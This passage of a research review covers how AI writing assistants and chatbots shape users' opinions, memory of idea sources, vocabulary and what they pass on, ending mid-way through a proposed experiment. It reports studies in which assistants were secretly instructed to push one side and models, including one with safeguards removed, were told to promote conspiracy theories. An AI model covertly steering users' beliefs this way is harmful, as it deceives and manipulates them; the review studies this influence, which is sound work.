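In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide whom to credit for text written with an AI. They asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a blog. Participants wrote one card themselves. GPT-3 supplied the text for the others, and participants could edit it, choose between three versions or accept it as it was. Participants tended to say that the AI's cards belonged to the AI. Yet when they filled in the author box, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned an AI for each kind of AI-written card.

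This gap between private feeling and public credit is called the ghostwriter effect, and it depends heavily on the form people fill in. In a follow-up, 96 people chose authors from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them named it. The first study gave people an empty box instead, which probably explains much of the missing credit, though the studies also differed in other ways. Even with the menu, crediting the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with feeling that the text belonged to it, so a byline is weak evidence of whether the writer feels the words are hers.

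Postcards contain no argument, and people can disown a sentence while embracing the opinion in it. In the experiments reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a paragraph about a political proposal and then received an AI's version, which they could edit. In the main study, they preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could delete what they didn't like. People like these may come to regard an AI's argument as their own even though they know it came from an AI.

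### Ordinary assistants and ordinary use

Every experiment here that measured writers' own opinions used paid participants, a short task and a survey soon afterwards. In the 2023 experiment, the session took 5.9 minutes on average and paid $1.50. Someone who has just written in favor of testing may want to give a consistent answer, and that motive could be gone by the next morning. Without a later survey, we don't know whether these shifts fade as quickly as those from conversations. They might last longer if people found the reasons themselves.

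We also don't know whether the effect on writers' opinions grows with repeated use. The eight-week chatbot experiment is weak evidence on this because many participants never saw the policy mentioned, whereas everyone in the autocomplete experiments was writing about the issue being studied.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, and *Reactive Writers* reuses the 2023 data. The effect has now appeared on six issues, so a replication by an unconnected team would be more useful than a test on a seventh issue.

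The biggest limitation is that the researchers biased the assistants on purpose. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported its assigned side. With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might mostly agree with its user.

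Röttger and colleagues tested assistants closer to the ones people use. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK gave their views on political proposals, and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote a paragraph for them. The model worked from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their own full paragraph, with no instruction to favor a side. Participants then had to make any edits needed for the model's paragraph to reflect their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and their edits were usually very small.

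On scales from 0 to 100, readers who knew nothing about the AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on their AI-assisted paragraphs than based on their own words. Most writers said they did not want to look more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 new writers, notices about such distortions did not reliably make them edit more or choose the AI's text less often.

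The study examined how readers perceived the writers, so it doesn't show whether the writers' own opinions became more extreme. But if people come to believe what they put their names to, an ordinary assistant could strengthen the opinions they already hold without converting anyone. Average opinion could then stay the same while supporters and opponents moved apart, so researchers would have to record each person's opinion before they wrote and check afterward whether it had moved further from the middle.

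## Do people remember that an idea came from an AI, and does it matter if they forget?

People often misremember whether an idea came from an AI, especially when they put the idea into words themselves. In the most thorough experiment so far, people took ideas from a chatbot, wrote a sentence about each, and a week later credited the AI with only 38% of those ideas. Forgetting the source probably has little effect on the belief, at least when people accepted the argument on its merits. But it is a serious problem for anyone tracing AI influence by asking people about it.

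### How people work out where an idea came from

The source monitoring framework, set out in 1993 by the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, holds that people infer the source of a memory from its qualities. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) explains that these include sights and sounds, the time and place, the feelings involved, and traces of the mental work that went into the thought. If Joan remembers the finance officer's voice when she recalls the point about teachers' pay, she will conclude that he told her. If she remembers struggling with the sum on the back of an envelope, she will conclude that she worked it out. When such cues are weak, she has to go by how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

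A chatbot's answers give Joan few cues for remembering where an idea came from. They all appear in the same window and in much the same tone, with no face or voice. They are also easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they thought of the idea themselves. If Joan then rewrites the answer as a speech, she gains real memories of working on the idea, and those memories suggest that it was hers.

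Cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, is sincerely claiming another person's idea as your own. In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups take turns naming examples of a category. When they later asked people to recall their own contributions, some participants listed other people's. We usually remember things we produced better than things we only read, but that doesn't always help us tell the two apart. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh that Zindulka and colleagues cite, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material from the experimenter, and later got the source of much of it wrong.

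### One week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They gave 184 people in the US and UK eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each, with each idea written as one to three keywords. Participants then wrote a sentence elaborating on each of their 40 ideas. They had to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and the software locked it for the rest. There were four combinations, since the idea and the sentence could each be written with or without AI.

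About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study would test their memory, so few of them probably kept notes.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
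|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences mainly as changes in odds. Compared with work done entirely without AI, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea came from the AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when it was the other way round. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95% drop in odds is not a 95% drop in accuracy. For work done without AI, the odds were

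0.924 / 0.076 ≈ 12.2.

A 95% drop leaves 5% of that, or about 0.61, and converting back to a probability gives

0.61 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.38.

Accuracy fell from 92% to 38%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The question had only two possible answers, so people were claiming about 62% of these AI ideas as their own.

How often people called an idea their own, whether or not they were right, helps explain why they did so badly. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the AI's. When the AI had helped with the sentence, they claimed 64% of their own ideas and 21% of the AI's. Who wrote the sentence changed how often they claimed an idea by 28 to 42 percentage points, about as much as who had the idea (30 to 43 points).

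The memory test showed participants only the sentences, so they may have recognized a sentence as theirs and assumed that the idea was too. Alternatively, the work of writing the sentence may have made the idea feel like theirs from the start. The source monitoring framework is consistent with both explanations.

If people were partly guessing from the sentence, the 92% overstates how well they remembered. Someone who remembered nothing about an idea, and always assumed it came from the same source as the sentence, would score well when the sources matched and badly when they didn't. Comparing work done entirely alone with work done with AI at both stages is probably a fairer measure of what AI use does to memory, because that assumption gives the right answer in both cases. In that comparison, accuracy about ideas fell from 92% to 79%.

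It's hard to say whether Joan would do better or worse than these participants. They produced 40 ideas in about 75 minutes, on problems they may not have cared about, while she had one conversation about a school she knows. But they could use the chatbot's writing style as a clue, which Joan couldn't do if she had rewritten the argument in her own words. In the AI conditions, participants had to paste in the chatbot's text and could only delete parts of it, so its style remained, and 58% mentioned style when they described how they decided.

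The experiment also had no condition in which people worked with another person, so it doesn't show that people forget the source of an idea more easily when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a colleague.

### Confidence and guessing

People did not know how bad their memories were. On a scale from 0 (very unsure) to 100 (very sure), their average confidence about the source was 80 for AI ideas they had written up themselves and 85 for work done entirely alone. For those AI ideas, the more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right (a correlation of −0.09). At the end, participants overestimated their total score by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

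A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each step from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this model, a participant

1. recognizes an item from the first session with probability *d* (item memory);
2. if she recognizes it, remembers its source with probability *s* (source memory);
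3. if she doesn't remember the source, guesses "AI" with probability *b*.

The chance that she both recognizes an AI item and attributes it correctly is then

d × [s + (1 − s) × b].

For ideas, the estimates were *d* = 0.86, *s* = 0.39 and *b* = 0.43. Of 100 AI ideas that people recognized, they would remember the source of 39 and guess for the other 61. About 26 of those guesses would be right, so they would score 65% despite remembering the source only 39% of the time. Source memory was better for sentences, at 0.62, which makes sense because participants had the sentences in front of them. When guessing, they leaned towards "AI" for sentences (0.60) but towards themselves for ideas.

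The model also requires unseen items, because some people will claim to recognize anything that looks familiar. Participants said they recognized about 29% of the sentences they had never seen.

The model can't validate the central claim about AI, although Zindulka and colleagues say it validated their main result. It has a single value of *s* for all ideas, so it doesn't estimate whether source memory was worse with AI than without. It also predicts about 65% accuracy for AI ideas no matter who wrote the sentence, but actual accuracy was 38% or 79%, depending on the writer. People with no source memory would get 43% right by guessing at the estimated rate, so for accuracy to fall to 38%, participants' guesses must have depended on the sentence. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that the model misses variation between items and treat its estimates as averages.

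### Memory for what people only read

Joan worked with the chatbot's answer, but people simply read much of what they get from AI. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice and remember that a text came from an AI when nobody asks them to. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements in simplified screenshots of six websites. Three sites, such as ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and three, such as Wikipedia, had human-written content. After a short unrelated task, participants saw the statements again, along with 42 new ones, and had to pick the website each came from or say it was new.

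Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial model to estimate how often people remembered the type of source after forgetting the website. The method relies on the mistakes people make when naming the website. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If she has forgotten the website but remembers that it was an AI, she might guess Gemini, but she won't guess Wikipedia. If she has forgotten both, she is as likely to pick a human site as an AI one, unless she tends to favor one type when guessing.

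The estimate was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. People remembered the statements themselves well (0.79), so they had paid attention to the content.

Participants hardly remembered any of the sources, so this doesn't show that AI is an especially forgettable one. Their estimated memory for the specific website was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. The two estimates for source type had standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Metzger and colleagues point out that people may not have looked at the sources in the first place, and they plan a follow-up with more prominent ones. For now, the result suggests that someone reading for facts may never commit to memory the source that an auditor would later ask about.

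### When a doubtful source wears off

People who distrust a source may become more persuaded by its claims once they forget where the claims came from. During the Second World War, researchers led by Carl Hovland compared the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who hadn't. The difference was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues suggested that the soldiers had at first distrusted the film because of who made it, and had then forgotten the source faster than the content. They called this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

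Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation, because people could still name the untrustworthy source when their opinions were measured again. Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the message and the source but stop connecting them. Joan might remember that she asked a chatbot about the budget but not think of it when someone mentions teachers' pay.

The effect turned out to be very hard to reproduce. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) recounts the conditions that Charles Gruder and colleagues identified for it in 1978. The message has to be persuasive on its own. A discounting cue, which is information that discredits the message, has to cancel that persuasion completely. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message while the message still has some force.

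Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find conditions that reliably produce the sleeper effect. It appeared most reliably when people noted the important arguments, learned only afterwards that the source was untrustworthy, and immediately rated how far they trusted it. In one experiment, people read a long message against a four-day work week. Six weeks later, agreement had risen among those who saw the discounting cue after the message, but not among those who saw it before. The researchers concluded that the message and the cue both fade, and that the sleeper effect appears when the cue fades faster.

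*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets. Among people who received a message with a reason to discount it, agreement rose on average by 0.08 standard deviations between the first and the later measurement. It rose by the same amount among people who received no message, so there was no sleeper effect overall in the strict sense. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.21 standard deviations over the same period, which accounts for most of the decline in the credible sources' advantage.

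Agreement rose by about 0.25 when the cue came after the message and people had the motivation or knowledge to think about the message. The type of cue also seemed to matter, since agreement rose by 0.22 after disclaimers stating that the message was false but by only 0.02 when the cue was a doubtful source. Part of that difference is due to timing, because the disclaimers always came after the message. When a doubtful source also came after the message, agreement rose by 0.09, with an interval that includes zero.

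These conditions don't fit chatbot use well. Joan opened the program herself, so she knew the source before she read the answer, and she saw no disclaimer that the answer was false. A notice at the end of an AI-written article would fit better, if it initially made readers discount the article.

### Labels that people believe but don't act on

AI labels made no detectable difference to how persuasive the messages were in the best test of them on policy arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message (by GPT-4o, according to the 2025 preprint) supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. One group was told the message came from an expert AI model, another was told it came from a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

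The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. AI-labeled messages were about as persuasive as unlabeled ones (a difference of 0.1 points, interval −1.7 to 2.0). They were 1 point less persuasive than human-labeled messages, but that difference could also be due to chance (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether people intended to share them.

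Forgetting a label can make a message more persuasive only if the label made it less persuasive to begin with. Gallegos and colleagues didn't survey people again later, but their interval puts a rough limit on any sleeper effect. At the unfavorable end of that interval, the AI label reduced the message's effect by 1.7 points compared with no label, so forgetting the label could restore at most 1.7 points. Even that limit is too high, because the message's own effect would also fade. If two fifths of the effect remained after a month, as in the large UK conversation experiments, the gap would shrink to about 0.7 points whether or not anyone forgot the label.

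These conditions favored the AI, though. The researchers had labeled it an expert and corrected the factual errors, and most people don't have strong views on the policies. The answers also date from 2024. Older participants did respond less favorably to the AI label than to the human one, and the study could have missed a small effect among the rest.

Labels have had clearer effects on other kinds of content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or a human had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of the label "false". Readers apparently assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found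 that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

The difference makes sense if people consider the source only when they need it. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, and readers of a headline have to trust whoever wrote it. An argument gives reasons that people can assess for themselves. Joan can see that the pupils will need teachers wherever they go, no matter who pointed it out. She can't assess the $250,000 figure that way, so she has to rely on its source. A sleeper effect is therefore more likely for invented statistics than for reasoning, but nobody seems to have tested this.

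Warning labels on false news raise the same worry. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the sleeper effect to these labels, giving the example of a reader who sees an article with a warning and later receives it from a friend without one. If she no longer connects the warning with the article, she may believe it the second time.

### When people trust the AI more

The AI label might also make an argument more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more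 persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade, and participants in pilot studies did rate AI as harder to persuade.

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found something similar with written messages, according to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*. In four experiments, people read an argument against their own position on an issue such as vaccination. When they thought an AI had written it, they were more open to it, more willing to share it, and less hostile to the other side. They saw the AI as better informed and less biased than a person, and didn't think it was trying to persuade them. This doesn't contradict the null result on policy support, because people can be open to an argument without accepting it.

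Results from conversations about conspiracy theories are mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking with a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite another study of such conversations in which the label given to the conversation partner made no significant difference.

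If people trust an argument more because it came from an AI, forgetting the source should weaken the argument's effect on their beliefs. Older research gives some support for this reversed sleeper effect. In Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis, the persuasive effect of messages from explicitly credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time, compared with 0.11 for messages with no information about the source. So the effect of forgetting an AI source depends on whether the person held the source against the argument, counted it in the argument's favor or ignored it.

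Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the local paper reports that the chatbot has been getting school budgets wrong. If Joan remembers where the $250,000 came from, she can check it. If she thinks she worked it out herself, the report will seem to have nothing to do with her. Zindulka and colleagues make the related point that people may trust a document too much when they mistake the AI's contributions for their own.

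### Asking people where their ideas came from

An auditor who asks people which of their ideas came from AI will get honest answers that undercount AI's contribution. Suppose members of several school boards wrote speeches containing 100 ideas in total, 40 of which came from chatbots. If they remembered the sources as accurately as the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment did, they would credit AI with about 20 ideas, 15 of them correctly. They would claim the other 80 as their own, including 25 that came from AI.

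If chatbots had also written the speeches, there would still be 40 AI ideas, but the members would credit AI with about 53, because they would wrongly attribute about 22 of their own 60 ideas to it. A survey could therefore report a large rise in AI ideas even though only the writer of the speeches had changed.

With known error rates, the auditor could correct the total. If *p* is the true share of AI ideas in speeches that people wrote themselves, the share they report will be about

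0.377p + 0.076(1 − p).

With *p* at 0.4, this gives 0.20, and an auditor who started from 0.20 could work back to 0.4. But these rates come from online participants remembering practical ideas after a week, and they could be very different for politicians after a year. Better estimates would come from comparing the answers of some of the people being audited with their saved chats. The correction would still apply only to the total, not show which of the 80 claimed ideas were the chatbot's.

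It also assumes that people report what they remember. In the postcard experiments, many people left the AI out of the author box moments after using it, too soon for forgetting to be a likely explanation. When someone says "I thought of it myself," an auditor can't tell whether they have forgotten or would rather not say, and their confidence is a poor guide. Asking on the same day would reduce forgetting but wouldn't make people more willing to credit the AI.

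Even people who remembered every source perfectly would know only where an idea came from, not whether it changed their views. Most people who wrote with biased autocomplete knew that they were using an AI and still denied that it had influenced them.

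## Do people pass an AI's arguments and wording on to others?

People pick up words from chatbots and use them when they talk. There is far less evidence that they pass on a chatbot's arguments. There seems to be no published experiment on what happens to the beliefs of someone like Walt, who heard the point about teachers' pay from Joan and never saw the chatbot's answer.

### Words that ChatGPT overuses

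In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that speakers may have picked up from ChatGPT. They used podcasts because people in unscripted conversation choose most of their words on the spot. Written text is weaker evidence, because when "delve" appears in a letter, the writer may have picked it up from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT may have written the letter. The 2026 version of the paper draws on 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

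The researchers began by measuring which words ChatGPT overuses. They took scientific abstracts from before its release, had three OpenAI models polish or clarify them, and compared the edited abstracts with the originals. A word's "GPT score" is

score = ln(odds in edited abstracts) − ln(odds in original abstracts),

where the odds are the share of abstracts that contain the word divided by the share that don't. A word found in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions would have odds of about 0.01 and 0.25, and a score of 3.2. "Delve" came top with a score above 4, so editing by a model multiplied its odds by more than 50.

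Next they removed scripted talk. They used software that tells voices apart to reject episodes with fewer than two speakers or fewer than four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch. Human coders rated short clips for filler words, hesitations and self-corrections. The researchers trained a program on those ratings to judge from the audio whether an episode was spontaneous, and it was about 90% accurate.

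### Speech in a world without ChatGPT

A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would prove little by itself, because words go in and out of fashion anyway. The researchers needed to know how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. They estimated this with the synthetic control method, which economists had used to study California's tobacco control program. There is only one California, so they compared it with a blend of other states whose smoking had followed the same path before the program began. Yakura and colleagues did the same with words:

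1. They recorded the share of episodes that contained "delve" in each month, starting six years before the release.
2. They gathered possible comparison words, called donors. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since speakers might swap one for the other, and any word that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.
3. They kept the 100 donors whose history looked most like that of "delve".
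4. They found the weighted average of those donors that best matched "delve" before the release. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 1.
5. They carried the same weighted average forward past the release, which gave an estimate of how common "delve" would otherwise have been.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). The share was 32% above the estimate in education podcasts and 31% above in business podcasts, but only 9% above in a sample from all categories. In sports podcasts, it was 7% below the estimate.

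To check that the method doesn't find effects everywhere, the researchers ran placebo tests. They treated each of the 100 donors as if it were the word ChatGPT had affected, built a synthetic version of it, and measured how much worse the match became after the release. The *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/(100 + 1), where *r* is the number of donors whose match worsened at least as much as the match for "delve". No donor's did, so *r* is 0 and *p* is about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 donors.

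In another placebo test, the researchers checked whether ChatGPT might have overused words that were already becoming popular before its release. They took the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no change in trend. With the real date, 28 of the 36 words rose, 13 of them clearly, and eight fell, two of them clearly.

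The weakest assumption is that ChatGPT didn't change how often people use the donor words, the neutral words used for comparison. Yakura and colleagues can't rule out that it did, but they argue that a gap between the words ChatGPT overuses and the neutral ones would still reflect ChatGPT's vocabulary.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. In the final six months of data, up to April 2026, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories (interval 7% to 57% below). By then OpenAI had made GPT-4o, which uses "delve" less, free to everyone, and the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing. The fall below the estimate suggests that some speakers now avoid the word, because if they had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to the old level. However, estimates are less reliable this long after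 ChatGPT's release. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up, perhaps because fewer people recognize them as signs of AI writing, so counting only "delve" in 2026 would miss ChatGPT's remaining influence on speech.

### A more cautious study and an experiment

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. Twenty words that earlier research had linked to AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from the larger study, but this could be chance because it went from roughly 30 uses to 50.

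The synonyms are this study's only estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI or ordinary language change explains the rise. "Align" was one of the five words that rose significantly, but after 2022 people on science podcasts had a new reason to say it, because they were discussing how to align AI with human values. The Lex Fridman podcast also supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so its vocabulary could account for part of the change. In the larger study, however, the rise in "delve" was essentially the same without the shows that used it most.

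Neither study can show where a particular speaker got a word. A podcast host might have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, a colleague's emails or another podcast. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word spread from one source with many contacts to people who never dealt with that source directly, but this shows only that such spread is possible.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether people pick up a chatbot's wording directly and use it later. Each person played a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the player had to guess which one. The researchers had told the chatbot to use only one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs such as "mug" and "cup". The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative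 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The words were chosen at random, so people's existing habits can't explain the difference. It is also about as large as the effect when people copy each other's words, so the effect may not be specific to chatbots. But the delay was only three minutes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether anyone was still saying "mug" the next day.

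### Why a borrowed word is not a borrowed belief

Using the word "delve" doesn't commit a speaker to any view, since Joan could delve into the case for closing the school or the case against it. Speakers choose most of their words automatically, which is probably why so few players noticed what they had copied, but accepting an argument usually involves some judgement about whether it is right.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss the chatbot's influence, because Walt can adopt its whole argument about teachers' pay without using any of the distinctive words in its answer. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread the same way vocabulary does, but counting words can't answer that.

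Counting words is also becoming less useful for detecting AI's influence on vocabulary. It worked because for about 18 months most people used one model, GPT-3.5, whose word choices were very unusual. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts from one large collection, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The figure was 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 slightly underuses the word. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the other telltale words either, and people now use several companies' models. These models could influence speech as much as GPT-3.5 did without leaving a word that researchers can count. Estimates of how much published text AI has written have the same problem when they rely on such words. To trace arguments, researchers would need a marker that people rarely come up with unaided, such as an invented citation.

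### What people would post

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people repeat an AI's position. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it.

A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects. When the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised belief by only 4.6.

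In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues counted people as willing to post if they put that likelihood above 50%. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share willing to post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. The changes were much smaller when the AI argued for the theory, even though three of the four models had raised belief a great deal:

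| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 is the exception because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory.

Only debunking clearly changed people's willingness to post about conspiracy theories. Willingness also rose when Claude and Grok promoted the theories, but these increases narrowly missed statistical significance with only about 160 people in each group, so promotion may still make people more willing to post. When Costello and colleagues looked only at conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking still changed willingness to post about three times as much as promotion did.

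They suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since spreading falsehoods can damage a reputation. That seems plausible for people who had chosen a theory they were unsure about. Posts are a poor guide to beliefs, because many people came to believe a theory more strongly without becoming willing to post in favor of it. Debunking also made people less willing to share a theory even when they believed it as much as before.

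The posts in this experiment were never shared outside the survey, so they couldn't pass the AI's arguments on to anyone or persuade them. The researchers scored which side each post took, but that score doesn't show whether the post repeated the AI's arguments or made the writer's own.

Passing a claim on also makes it harder to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims for the people it had misled, and their belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started. But if Joan had already given Walt a false figure, correcting her would not change what he believed.

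### The next conversation

An AI could also affect how people talk to each other. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot always agreed with the student, always disagreed, or gave both sides. The chatbot that always disagreed changed the most minds. Among students who talked to it, 59% switched position or became unsure, compared with 31% for the chatbot that gave both sides.

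In the conversation that followed, students who had talked with the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked with the disagreeable one. This is weak evidence, because the statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent when they came from only 83 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The human partner was also a research assistant following a script, so the study could not test whether students changed another person's opinion.

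Another experiment did find an effect on the second person. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation for online chats. In randomly chosen chats, GPT-3 suggested more polite or understanding wording for some of one partner's messages, and that partner accepted two thirds of the suggestions. These chats made people more willing to respect their political opponents, and the effect was particularly clear for the partner without the assistant.

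So an AI can affect someone who only reads messages that another person chose to send. But the assistant changed the tone of the messages, not their arguments, and as the researchers had predicted, views on gun policy did not shift systematically. We therefore can't tell from this result whether an AI's argument, passed on in the same way, would have changed anyone's views.

### What survives retelling

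Even when people repeat something, they change it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) summarizes decades of research on human retelling, which has found that stories become simpler and more alike, expressions of doubt fade, and claims lose their connection to a source. *Through the grapevine* (Carlson) followed political information from official reports to news outlets to other people, and found that what people told each other differed from the news articles.

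Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how text changes when AIs repeatedly retell it. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word invented news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to pass on the important parts. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 100 times. Of 26 details in the original, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. In another test that began with several competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones were lost. People who read the final versions found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

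This is relevant to what happens before an answer reaches Joan, for instance when one program summarizes another's summary, but it doesn't show how Joan would retell the answer. Attributions disappear whether programs or people pass an answer on, and that matters for tracing. Joan might tell Walt, "ChatGPT thinks the saving could be nearer $250,000," and Walt might tell parents that the saving is $250,000, leaving out the AI even though nobody has forgotten it or hidden it.

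The clearest demonstration that something from a machine can pass from person to person comes from an experiment with a game. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach much larger rewards. In groups made up only of humans, one participant in 600 found it.

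The researchers put players into groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the eight first-generation players were computer programs that had learned the best strategy through extensive practice. Each later player chose someone from the previous generation to copy. From the third generation on, there were only humans to copy, yet the strategy lasted to the end in nine of the 15 groups. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation could also describe the strategy in writing, so many of them understood it.

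Arguments probably spread less reliably than the players' moves did. Each player saw the average scores of five randomly drawn members of the previous generation, and 87% chose to copy the highest scorer. They also watched recordings of the exact moves. Walt has no score to help him judge whether the point about teachers' pay is right, and he has only Joan's version of it.

### An experiment on the second person

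Research on television suggests that it is worth measuring how an AI's arguments affect people who hear them secondhand. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, talking with people who have watched partisan news may change opinions more than watching it does. James Druckman and two colleagues tested this with video clips about the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Experiments with AI have come close to this design. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined group discussions about AI in healthcare and added arguments that nobody had yet mentioned. But everyone in the group read the bot's messages, so the study couldn't isolate what people learned from each other.

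An experiment to fill the gap could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit pairs of people who know each other, and ask both for their opinion of a school closure a few weeks in advance.
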